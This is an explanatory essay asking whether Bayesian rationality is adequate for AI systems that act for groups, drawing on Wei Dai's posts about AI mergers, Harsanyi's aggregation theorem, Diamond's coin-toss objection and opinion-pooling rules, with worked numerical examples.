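# Is Bayesian rationality adequate for AI systems that represent groups?

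## What Bayesian rationality asks of one agent, and what changes for a group

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and much of philosophy, of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The agent has one probability function, which represents its beliefs, and one utility function, which represents its values. It picks the option with the highest expected utility and revises its probabilities as evidence arrives. In September 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued on SL4, a mailing list about future AI, that this standard was made for individuals and does not seem adequate for AIs that must represent groups. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) covers both AIs formed when several existing ones merge and AIs that people design from the start to benefit a whole group or society.

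In July, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) described a merger in which two AIs build a third and give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI maximises expected utility under a linear combination of their probabilities and a linear combination of their utility functions. By September, Dai had found cases in which two AIs would reject such a merger, one involving conflicting goals and another involving conflicting beliefs. We need the theory for a single agent before we can see what those cases threaten.

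### One agent, one decision

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) uses a fictional story of two gentlemen who must decide whether to fight a duel. One is cautious and dreads losing; the other is reckless and does not mind dying. Considered alone, the cautious man faces three possibilities. He would win if he were the stronger, but lose if his opponent were stronger, or if the two were equally strong and his opponent had the better weapon.

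A probability function gives each of these states of the world a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. The cautious man assigns 0.85 to being stronger, 0.05 to being weaker and 0.10 to facing a better weapon. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much he wants it, with 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the states that lead to that outcome. For fighting, this is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, slightly more than the 0 for not fighting, so he fights.

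Now he learns that his opponent does not have a better weapon. He updates by conditionalisation, which sets the probability of the states that the evidence excludes to 0 and rescales the other probabilities so that they again sum to 1. He divides 0.85 and 0.05 by 0.90, which gives about 0.94 and 0.06, and the expected utility of the duel rises to about 0.67. His utilities do not change. A Bayesian agent is one that has one probability function and one utility function, maximises expected utility and updates in this way.

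### The axioms

Utilities can't be observed, so decision theorists start with preferences between options, state conditions, called axioms, that rational preferences should meet, and derive utilities from preferences that meet them. The dispute about groups is mostly about three of these axioms.

Given any two options, a Bayesian agent must prefer one or be indifferent, and its preferences must not run in a circle. The first requirement, completeness, is open to doubt even for one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares making two more people literate with having two more people reach the age of sixty. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must have a ranking of these.

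Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the 1950s. In a version with a hundred tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many take the certain money. But if the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. This switch violates independence, because both options changed in the same way. The axiom therefore had critics before anyone applied it to groups, although most decision theorists find it compelling in the abstract.

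Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is the classic treatment of choice without given probabilities, called a related idea the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy now. In Savage's formal version, when two options yield the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them cannot depend on what that shared outcome is.

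State-independence of values is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook. It requires that an agent who prefers one outcome to another does so whichever state turns out to be actual. Savage needed this condition to infer beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails reveals that she thinks heads more likely only if the prize is worth as much to her after heads as after tails. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the businessman's reasoning to motivate both the formal sure-thing condition and state-independence, yet neither condition implies the other. A group agent can easily satisfy one and violate the other.

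### Why obey them, and whose purse is it?

One defence of the theory rests on representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries satisfy ordering, independence and continuity if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it. Savage's theorem also derives a unique probability function. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore accepts expected utility. But both theorems start from a single preference relation. Two duellists have two preference relations, and neither theorem provides a way to combine them.

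The other defence is that betting rates that violate the laws of probability always permit a set of bets that guarantees a loss, while rates that obey them never do, at least when the number of bets is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this defence to Frank Ramsey. Suppose someone gives probability 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. On the usual assumption that people will pay for bets in line with their probabilities, he will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false. He will then have spent $1.02 to receive exactly one dollar. Similar arguments support conditionalisation.

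When members of a group disagree, whether their bets guarantee a loss depends on who pays. Like the cautious man, the reckless man assigns probability 0.85 to his own victory. Suppose a bookmaker sells each of them, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the buyer is the man who would win. Each expects to gain 5 cents, but together they pay $1.60 and collect $1. If they keep their money separate, one gains 20 cents and the other loses 80, though each made a reasonable bet given his own beliefs. If they share an account, it loses 60 cents whichever man would win.

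Pettigrew (2022), in *Should we agree?*, credits this observation to J. Ryder and Donald Gillies, but thinks it proves less than it seems to. Exposure to one unlucky series of bets does not make a set of beliefs bad, even for a single person, because the same beliefs might serve very well in other decisions. Pettigrew instead measures the practical value of a belief by averaging over all the decisions that could come up, weighted by how likely they are. On natural assumptions, this measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that everyone expects their own probability to score better than any alternative.

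The squared error is a familiar rule of that type. The two men assign probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 to the claim that the cautious man would win. Their squared errors add up to 0.745 whether the claim is true or false. If both had assigned 0.5, the total would be 0.5 in either case, so agreeing on 0.5 is certain to reduce their total error. But it would raise the error of the man who was right from 0.0225 to 0.25.

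So the improved argument also requires the group's members to pool their money, or at least to share an interest in the total. Pettigrew accepts this and limits the conclusion to groups that aim to maximise their members' total utility or the total value of their beliefs, and that have some means of reaching agreement, which excludes sworn enemies. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, had also repaired Gillies's version and found that it applies to fewer groups than Gillies intended.

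For AI, this restriction favours Bayesian rationality. A merged AI of the kind Dai described holds all its predecessors' assets, so it has a single purse. If it bets on the cautious man's beliefs in the morning and on the reckless man's in the afternoon, it loses the 60 cents, and it can keep losing money this way. That is a good reason for it to have a single probability function, but it doesn't determine which one, or ensure that the people or machines behind the AI would welcome the result.

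### Acting for several members

A group agent is a single decision-maker, such as a board, a state or an AI, that acts for several members. When the agent is a machine built for them, the members are also called principals. Dietrich observes that economists routinely model households, firms and governments as single rational choosers and would like some assurance that their members' attitudes could combine to form one. Someone building a representative for actual people also wants a method for combining those people's attitudes.

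To count as a representative, the group agent is usually expected to satisfy at least the ex ante Pareto condition. This means that if every member prefers one option to another before the uncertainty is resolved, judging by their own probabilities and utilities, the agent prefers it too. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty*, describe the field's aim as collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. The field is based on Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, in which a condition of this kind serves as the democratic requirement.

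There are two natural ways to build the agent. Ex ante aggregation takes each member's expected utility, computed with that member's own beliefs, and combines those. Ex post aggregation first combines the beliefs into one probability function and the values into one utility function, and only then computes an expected utility. With equal weights, and with the two states in which the reckless man would win taken together, Dietrich's duel comes out like this:

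| | Probability that the cautious man would win | Utility if the cautious man wins | Utility if the reckless man wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 0.85 | 1 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Reckless man | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Ex post average | 0.50 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Ex ante average | none | none | none | 0.475 |

Not fighting is worth 0 to everyone. Both men want to fight because each assigns the duel a positive expected utility, so the ex ante average is also positive, which ranks the duel above not fighting. In this one choice, the ex post agent does everything Bayesian rationality requires, yet it calls off the duel against the wishes of both people it represents.

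The ex ante method is not simply better, because it fails the conditions whose cells are empty in its row. Its 0.475 is the sum of two parts. The states in which the cautious man would win contribute half of 0.85 × 1 from him and nothing from his opponent, or 0.425. The states in which the reckless man would win contribute half of 0.15 × (−5) plus half of 0.85 × 1, or 0.05, so there the group ranks a victory for the reckless man slightly above no duel. If the reckless man instead won in the states where the cautious man is stronger, the sum would be half of 0.85 × (−5) plus half of 0.15 × 1, or −2.05, far below no duel. The group ranks the same outcome differently in different states because its ranking mostly reflects the preferences of the cautious man in the states he thinks likely, and those of his opponent in the others. This violates state-independence, but the sure-thing condition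 still holds because the total is a sum over states.

The ex post agent also has a weakness, which is that its choices depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. A utility function fixes only the relative sizes of a person's preferences, so multiplying all of the reckless man's utilities by five changes none of his choices. But it raises the group's average utility for his victory from −2 to 0 and the expected utility of the duel from −0.75 to 0.25, so the ex post agent now prefers to fight. Whoever combines people's utilities has to decide how their scales compare, which a single agent never has to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that preferences alone do not settle that comparison.

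### Can it, would they, should it?

Three different questions tend to run together at this point, and Dai's message touches all of them.

A group can trivially be a Bayesian agent, because it satisfies every axiom if it adopts the cautious man's probabilities and utilities and ignores his opponent. Whether a group can be Bayesian is a substantive question only if we also set a condition on how the group's attitudes depend on its members', and the answer varies with the condition. Dietrich also separates maximising expected utility at a given moment from updating by conditionalisation over time. He concludes that a group can do both, provided it is required to follow unanimous preferences only when the members share the same beliefs.

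Whether the members would agree to create such an agent is a matter of bargaining, in which each member compares the new agent with what he expects to get without it. The cautious man expects 0.10 from the duel and the reckless man expects 0.85, but the ex post agent in the table offers them both 0, so neither would agree. Dai's cases of failed merger are evidence about which agents will come into existence by consent.

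A refusal to sign does not settle whether a group ought to be Bayesian. The two gentlemen agree to fight only because the cautious man is so confident that he would win. The reckless man, who does not count defeat as a loss, would fight at any odds. The cautious man would refuse if he put his chances of winning below five in six, and the reckless man puts those chances at 0.15. A representative who cared about both might do well to stop them. One can also hold, as some of the proposals examined in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* do, that collective decisions should meet different requirements from individual ones. Dai moves rather quickly from AIs that merge to AIs that people design for a society. Each merging AI can veto the merger, but a citizen has no such veto over an AI designed for society, so the citizens' hypothetical refusal does not predict what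 will be built. Their refusal matters only if the AI ought to respect what they all prefer, even when they prefer it for incompatible reasons, and the merger cases do not establish that ethical premise.

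## Adding up utilities, and the objection from fairness, 1955 to 1977

The Bayesian group in the duel overruled both its members because they disagreed about who would win. If the members of a group agree on all the probabilities, the group can be a Bayesian agent and still respect every unanimous preference. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that such a group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

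Adding up people's welfare was an old idea with little argument behind it. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on everyone it affects, but never explained why they should sum them rather than combine them another way. Harsanyi began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by describing the idea's decline. Critics doubted that anyone could measure utilities and compare them between people, and the economist Abram Bergson had recommended that each person choose whatever formula for social welfare suited their own values.

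Harsanyi brought risk into the study of collective choice. As Mongin and Pivato (2016) recount, Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice is most naturally read as about people who know what each alternative involves. Harsanyi instead took the theory von Neumann and Morgenstern had built for individuals' gambles and applied it to society.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem is about lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes, where a lottery gives each outcome a known probability. It has three conditions. Each member ranks the lotteries in accordance with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms, including independence. Finally, whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too, which economists call Pareto indifference. In the form that Coulhon and Mongin (1989) give, the group's utility function must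 then be

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where uᵢ is the utility function of member i, the a's are weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Pareto indifference alone allows weights of zero or less. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, explain that all the weights can be positive under a condition called strong Pareto, which requires the group to prefer one lottery to another if some member does and no member has the opposite preference. Conversely, any group that maximises a sum with positive weights satisfies all of these conditions, so with shared probabilities a group can be both Bayesian and respectful of its members.

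Suppose a town with two residents, Ann and Ben, will build a library, a pool, a hall or nothing. Ann's utilities for these are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 1, 0.6 and 0. The town, as a decision-maker, assigns 2 to the library, 1 to the pool and 0 to nothing. These values determine what it must assign to the hall, as two lotteries show. The first gives an even chance of the hall or nothing. The second gives the library with probability 0.3, the pool with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Ann and Ben each expect 0.3 from either lottery, so both are indifferent between them, and the town must be too. The second lottery is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 to the town, so the hall must be worth twice that, 1.8, which equals Ben's utility for it plus twice Ann's.

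The general proof is geometric. Plot each lottery as a point on a floor, with Ann's expected utility along one side and Ben's along the other, and let the height above that point be the town's expected utility. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries at the same point on the floor have the same height, so the heights form a single surface. Now mix two lotteries half and half. Ann's expected utility for the mixture is the average of her expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of Ben's and the town's. The mixture therefore lies exactly halfway along the straight line between the two original points, in height as well as on the floor. A surface that contains every straight line between its points is flat, and the height of a flat surface is a constant plus a fixed slope times each coordinate. Those slopes are the weights. With more members the floor has more dimensions,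 but the argument is the same. (Harsanyi's own proof was incomplete, and Epstein and Segal refer readers to later, rigorous ones.)

The town's heights average out in this way only because its ranking satisfies independence. Without that axiom the surface could curve.

### The probabilities and the weights

The theorem also requires Ann, Ben and the town to use the same probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, observe that it relies on known, objective probabilities, which may not exist for events such as a war or a financial crisis in 2060. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the result no longer holds when members have different beliefs.

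The theorem's conditions don't fix the weights. With weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben, the town builds the library, which scores 2 against the hall's 1.8. With weights of 1 and 1, it builds the hall, which scores 1.2 against the library's 1. Both versions of the town satisfy every condition. Even "equal weights" has no fixed meaning here, because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary, as it was in the duel. If all of Ann's utilities are doubled, the town that gave her a weight of 2 can be described as adding her utilities to Ben's unweighted. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

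In 1953, Harsanyi had already represented equal treatment by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and who maximises expected utility. Such an observer averages the members' utilities, so everyone counts equally. But before she can calculate this average, she must compare being Ann in a town with a library to being Ben in a town with a pool, so we can't derive comparisons between people from her choice.

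Another method rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Pivato and Tchouante mention that Brandl derived such a rule from axioms in 2021. It is easy to apply, but it treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as the same size for everyone. Ann might be heartbroken to lose the library while Ben only mildly prefers the pool, and the result would not reflect that difference.

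The theorem also takes one set of preferences as given. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) set out to prove a version for many possible sets of preferences, which social choice theory still lacked. In Harsanyi's version, a group could double Ann's weight whenever she changed her mind about the pool and still satisfy every condition at each moment. A representative that serves the same people for years needs another rule to prevent this.

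### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had not shown that groups should add up welfare. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are numbers that reproduce a person's ranking of gambles, and they may not be proportional to how well the person's life goes. Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare, which is measured on some independent scale. One policy gives them welfare levels of 9 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4. Total welfare is 9 under the first policy and 8 under the second, so a traditional utilitarian chooses the first. Total utility is 3 under the first and 4 under the second, so with equal weights Harsanyi's group chooses the second. Harsanyi's theorem holds for this group even though the group doesn't maximise total welfare.

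In 1976 Sen granted that the group's von Neumann-Morgenstern values must be a linear combination of the members', but denied that people who talk about welfare have to mean those values. Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while disguising this with different terminology, and called this a "camouflage operation".

Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good reason to. In her view, earlier talk about well-being did not settle which numerical scale it referred to, just as calling one cube "twice as big" as another could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi gave utilitarianism one of its possible precise meanings and then showed that, in that sense, it followed from his assumptions.

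Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently, by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assuming that it can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. The group's weighted sum is then a version of the utilitarian one. But this assumption can fail in the square-root case if there is a third policy that gives the two people 0 and 9. A utilitarian ranks both unequal policies above the equal one. No positive weights on the square roots produce that ranking, because the first person's weight would have to be more than twice the second's, and the second's more than twice the first's.

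Sen's objection does not defeat the case for a Bayesian group, since the group's choices are the same whatever we call the numbers it adds. The objection matters more for the weights, because people usually defend a set of weights by appealing to welfare, and they then need some reason to think that the utilities measure it.

### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond went further in 1967 by objecting to the requirement that a group's preferences satisfy independence. In his example, as Epstein and Segal describe it, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It gives their interests equal weight, so it is indifferent between giving the good to A and giving it to B. It could also toss a fair coin. Many people think the toss is strictly better than simply giving the good to either citizen, because it gives both a fair chance.

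No weighted sum of utilities can rank tossing a coin for the good above both giving it to A and giving it to B. Suppose having the good is worth 1 to each citizen and going without it is worth 0, and let their weights be a and b. Giving the good to A scores a, giving it to B scores b, and the toss scores the average, (a + b)/2. An average can't exceed the larger of the two scores, so the toss can at best tie with both options, which happens when the weights are equal.

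Strictly preferring the coin toss conflicts with the independence axiom. The government is indifferent between "A gets it" and "B gets it". If each is mixed with an even chance of "A gets it", the first mixture still gives A the good for certain, and the second is the coin toss. Independence requires the government to be indifferent between these two as well, so anyone who strictly prefers the toss must reject the axiom. (The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant also rejected it for groups, in 2022.) Preferring the toss does not violate unanimity, because A would rather have the good outright and B would rather have the toss.

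Some of the appeal of a coin toss is compatible with Harsanyi's view. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against partiality and oppression. A Bayesian group can accept the second reason. If officials who choose freely tend to favour their friends, a lottery leads to better outcomes, which the group can count in the ordinary way. Diamond excludes this reason by stipulating that the outcomes in his example are equally good, which leaves only the claim that the chance itself is worth something.

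### Harsanyi's reply and Sen's answer

Harsanyi replied in 1975 with *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions: Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?* He saw no reason why the sure-thing principle should bind individuals but not societies. He argued that anyone who found his formula not egalitarian enough should reject the condition that ties the group's preferences to its members' and keep the rationality axioms. He still maintained in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) that these axioms were inescapable for policy decisions.

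This puts the burden of proof on Diamond, but it does not refute him. An individual who tosses a coin between two equally good holidays treats nobody unfairly, whereas a government that withholds a good from B owes B a justification. That may be the difference that Harsanyi could not find.

His other argument, as Epstein and Segal report it, was that even if chance had moral value, an official lottery would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and life history have already distributed people's circumstances at random. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If the state could use genetic engineering to reshuffle people's genes at random, hardly anyone would think this morally better than leaving their genes alone, yet someone who values random allocation seems committed to thinking so.

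Sen (1977), in *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions*, called Harsanyi's critique interesting and important, but pointed out that it concerned a relatively small part of the lecture Harsanyi was criticising. He also used the gene example against Harsanyi. A utilitarian would be indifferent to reshuffling the genes, since the same set of lives would result with different names attached. That is consistent with Harsanyi's view, because he had claimed only that the reshuffle would be no improvement. But most people think it would be worse, and a sum of utilities doesn't explain why, unless the procedure itself is costly or frightening.

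Epstein and Segal's explanation is that before birth everyone had an equal claim to the best genes, and chance decided who got them. After birth the claims are no longer equal, so another random draw would take something from people who had already won fairly. They extend the idea to a future in which organ transplants are free and safe. If someone's organ fails, society could leave him to bear it, or choose a citizen at random and force the two to exchange organs. Utilitarianism, as they apply it, ranks these policies equally, while their theory favours leaving the healthy citizen alone.

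Epstein and Segal concede that their theory does not determine the moment from which fairness is judged, or what claims people had at that moment. Suppose the army must draft one of two people, who differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. If a rule that green-eyed people are drafted was in force before they were born, the chance assignment of their eye colours arguably served as the lottery. If the government invents the rule today, it looks arbitrary. Two officials could accept the whole theory and still disagree about whether the green-eyed recruit has already had his chance.

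### Will the group want to toss again?

To show that one can value the toss without incoherence, Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other requirements, both about pairs of options between which the group is indifferent. First, if some members prefer one option and others prefer the other, the group must strictly prefer an even chance of each, which independence forbids. Second, the group must be indifferent to swapping the two options' probabilities in a lottery, for example from one third and two thirds to two thirds and one third, which independence already implies. The group meets these requirements, along with continuity and strong Pareto, exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities that rises with each of them and favours an even compromise between equally good but different distributions.

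The product of two people's expected utilities is a simple example. If the good is worth 2 to each citizen and going without it is worth 1, Diamond's options come out as follows:

| Option | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Give the good to B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Toss a coin that A wins one time in three | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3 | 2.22 |

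A group that maximises the product tosses the fair coin. If A wins and the group applies the same formula again, handing over the good scores 2 and a fresh toss scores 2.25, so it tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever receives the good. The group would keep tossing even if each toss cost the members a little.

Epstein and Segal reply that, after the toss, the group should evaluate each remaining option together with what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. If it now gives the good to A, and would otherwise have given it to B, each had an expected utility of 1.5 before the toss, for a product of 2.25. If it gives A only another toss, while B would have received the good outright, A's expected utility was 1.25 and B's was 1.75, for a product of about 2.19. The first product is higher, so the group gives A the good.

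They give a second example with a subtler temptation. Two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, while one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The best plan under the product formula is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If person 1 wins the health, keeping to this plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving person 2 all the money gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a group that applies the product formula afresh after the toss breaks its promise to the winner. The updated formula, u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, gives 172 for keeping the plan and 156 for breaking it.

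Diamond can answer the charge of endless tossing, but the answer requires the group's preferences to depend on things that can no longer happen, and the group has to remember them. A group that satisfies independence avoids this, because the branch that did not occur contributes the same amount to both sides of every comparison and cancels. A Bayesian group therefore makes the same choices whether it considers only what can still happen or sticks to its original plan.

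The product formula also requires someone to decide where zero lies on each person's utility scale, which makes no difference to a ranking by sums. It doesn't require a common unit for everyone, as a sum does, because doubling all of A's utilities doubles every option's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If having the good were worth 101 to each citizen and going without it 100, the toss would score 10,100.25, against 10,100 for giving the good to either citizen outright. The group would then barely care about fairness, even though the gap between winning and losing is still 1.

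### Writing fairness into the outcomes

A defender of Bayesian groups can try to keep both independence and the preference for the toss by describing outcomes more fully. Epstein and Segal define a social state as a complete description of everyone's situation, and Greaves requires outcomes to include everything that matters to anyone's well-being. If it is bad for B to be passed over without a chance, then "A has the good because an official chose him" and "A has the good because he won a toss" are different outcomes.

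Suppose the winner's utility is always 1, while the loser's is 0 after an official decision but 0.2 after a fair toss. Total utility is then 1 after an official decision and 1.2 after a toss, whoever wins, so a group that adds up utilities now prefers the toss. This preference does not violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two official decisions. Nor does the group want to toss again after A wins fairly, because total utility is already 1.2 and another toss can't improve on it. The description of the outcome now includes the history that Epstein and Segal put into the group's updated formula.

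But if such descriptions are allowed too freely, the axioms rule out nothing. The people in Allais's experiment could say that winning nothing feels worse when they might have had $2,400 for certain. Someone with circular preferences could say that an apple he chose over a pear is a different outcome from an apple he chose over a plum. The theory therefore has to restrict which differences count.

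The fuller descriptions also create impossible lotteries. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields "A has the good because he won a fair toss" with certainty. No government could offer this lottery, because a toss that A is certain to win is not fair. The group would still have to rank such lotteries, and nobody could observe it choosing between them.

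Pareto indifference also restricts the new descriptions. Suppose A and B care only about who ends up with the good. Each is then indifferent between A winning by decision and A winning by toss, so the group must be indifferent too, and the same holds if B wins. The richer descriptions therefore have the same utilities as the old ones, and the toss is again no better than handing the good to A. Fairness can influence Harsanyi's group only through members who care about it. Anyone who thinks A and B are owed a fair chance, even if neither minds how the government decides, must either give up independence, as Diamond did, or let the group prefer one outcome to another when all its members are indifferent between them.

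## Combining probabilities into one opinion, from 1961

Harsanyi's theorem covers only groups whose members all use the same probabilities. If Ann is fairly sure that people will use a new library and Ben doubts it, the town needs a single probability before it can calculate any expected utility. An opinion pool is a rule that combines several probability functions into one. Most work on such rules assumes that members want the same things and disagree only about the facts, like company directors who all want their firm to make money.

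### Three pools

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on what they want but disagree about how likely each of three possible states is. Ann gives the states probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Ben gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

The linear pool takes a weighted average. For any event E, the group's probability is

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E)

where the weights are never negative and sum to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace this rule to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. With equal weights, the group gives the three states 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35.

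The geometric pool multiplies where the linear pool adds, and it starts from single states rather than events:

P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

The weights again sum to 1, and c is the number that makes the states' probabilities sum to 1. With two equally weighted members, each state's value before rescaling is the square root of the product of the two members' probabilities for it. For Ann and Ben these square roots are 0.346, 0.245 and 0.245, which rescale to 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293.

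The multiplicative pool leaves out the roots:

P(s) = c × P₀(s) × P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₙ(s)

P₀ is a fixed function that corrects for what the members believed before they had any evidence of their own. If they began by giving every state the same probability, P₀ makes no difference. The products for Ann and Ben are then 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Dietrich and List see a different use for each rule. The linear pool can serve as a fair compromise between people, whatever their opinions are based on. They recommend the geometric pool for members who interpret the same evidence differently, and the multiplicative pool for members who each have separate evidence.

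### What averaging preserves

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, compare these rules by the tests they pass, including the following:

| Test | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| If members agree on one event's probability, the group adopts it | Yes | No | No |
| If members agree on every probability, the group adopts them all | Yes | Yes | No |
| The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
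| Pooling and conditionalising on an event give the same result in either order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Events that every member considers independent remain independent | No | No | No |

A linear pool that gives one member all the weight passes every test, so the answers in the table are for pools in which at least two members have some weight. Giving one member all the weight can be reasonable. Elkin and Pettigrew mention the head of an intelligence agency who started with the same opinions as her officers and has seen every report that any of them has seen.

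Any rule that considers each event separately and preserves complete agreement must be a linear pool, provided there are at least three states. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, as did Kevin McConway in 1981. If all the members give state 2 a probability of 0, the group must do so too. It would if they also agreed about everything else, and their other opinions can't affect its probability for state 2. The group must then give "state 1 or state 2" the same probability as state 1 alone, so it must use the same formula for both events. Similar comparisons link all the other events. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, the formula must preserve sums. So if Ann raises her probability for an event by 0.1, the group's probability rises by a fixed amount wherever she started, and her weight is the group's rise divided by hers.

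The theorem also rules out giving each member more weight on the questions she knows most about. If Ann had all the weight on state 1 and Ben had all of it on states 2 and 3, the group's probabilities would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 1.4.

Considering events separately prevents anyone from influencing the result by redrawing the list of possibilities. The geometric pool doesn't prevent this. It gives state 3 a probability of 0.293, but would give it 0.290 if the group treated states 1 and 2 as a single state. The linear pool gives 0.35 in both cases. Dietrich and List still doubt that every event should be considered separately. They see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and about wind.

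Elkin and Pettigrew add an argument from accuracy, measured by strictly proper scoring rules such as the squared error. If a group adopts probabilities that are not a weighted average of its members', there are always other probabilities that every member expects to be more accurate. For instance, a linear pool with a weight of about 0.59 for Ann gives 0.437, 0.259 and 0.304, and Ann and Ben would both expect these to have a smaller squared error than their geometric pool. The expected improvement is less than 0.002 for each of them, so they have little reason on grounds of accuracy to care which rule they use here.

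### When evidence arrives

Now Ann and Ben both learn that state 3 is false. Ann's probability for state 1 becomes 0.6/0.9, or 0.667, and Ben's becomes 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The group can either pool their old opinions and then conditionalise, or wait for them to conditionalise and then pool the results.

| Pool | State 1, if the group pools first | State 1, if the members conditionalise first |
|---|---|---|
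| Linear, equal weights | 0.615 | 0.583 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Multiplicative | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Conditionalising removes state 3 and leaves each member's ratio between the other two states unchanged, at 2 to 1 for Ann and 1 to 1 for Ben. Under geometric and multiplicative pooling, the group's ratio depends only on these two ratios, so the result is the same whether the evidence arrives before or after pooling.

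For the linear pool, the order does matter. Someone who wanted the group to believe in state 1 could reveal the evidence only after the members had pooled their opinions, and Dietrich and List warn about this kind of manipulation. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that the two orders give the same result only if the members gave the evidence the same probability, if they have the same opinion after taking it into account, or if one of them has all the weight.

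The difference comes from the weights. When the group pools first, its probability for state 1 becomes (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.615. This is an average of Ann's 0.667 and Ben's 0.5, weighted by the probabilities they gave to what turned out to be true, 0.9 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben. When the members conditionalise first, the group averages the same two numbers with equal weights and gets 0.583.

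In 1968, Howard Raiffa described a way to fix this. The group multiplies each member's weight by the probability the member gave the evidence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Ann's new weight is 0.9/1.3, or 0.692, and Ben's is 0.308. The average of their new opinions is then 0.692 × 0.667 + 0.308 × 0.5 = 0.615, the same as when the group pools before updating. In effect, the group treats each weight as the probability that this member is the one to trust, and updates that probability by conditionalisation too.

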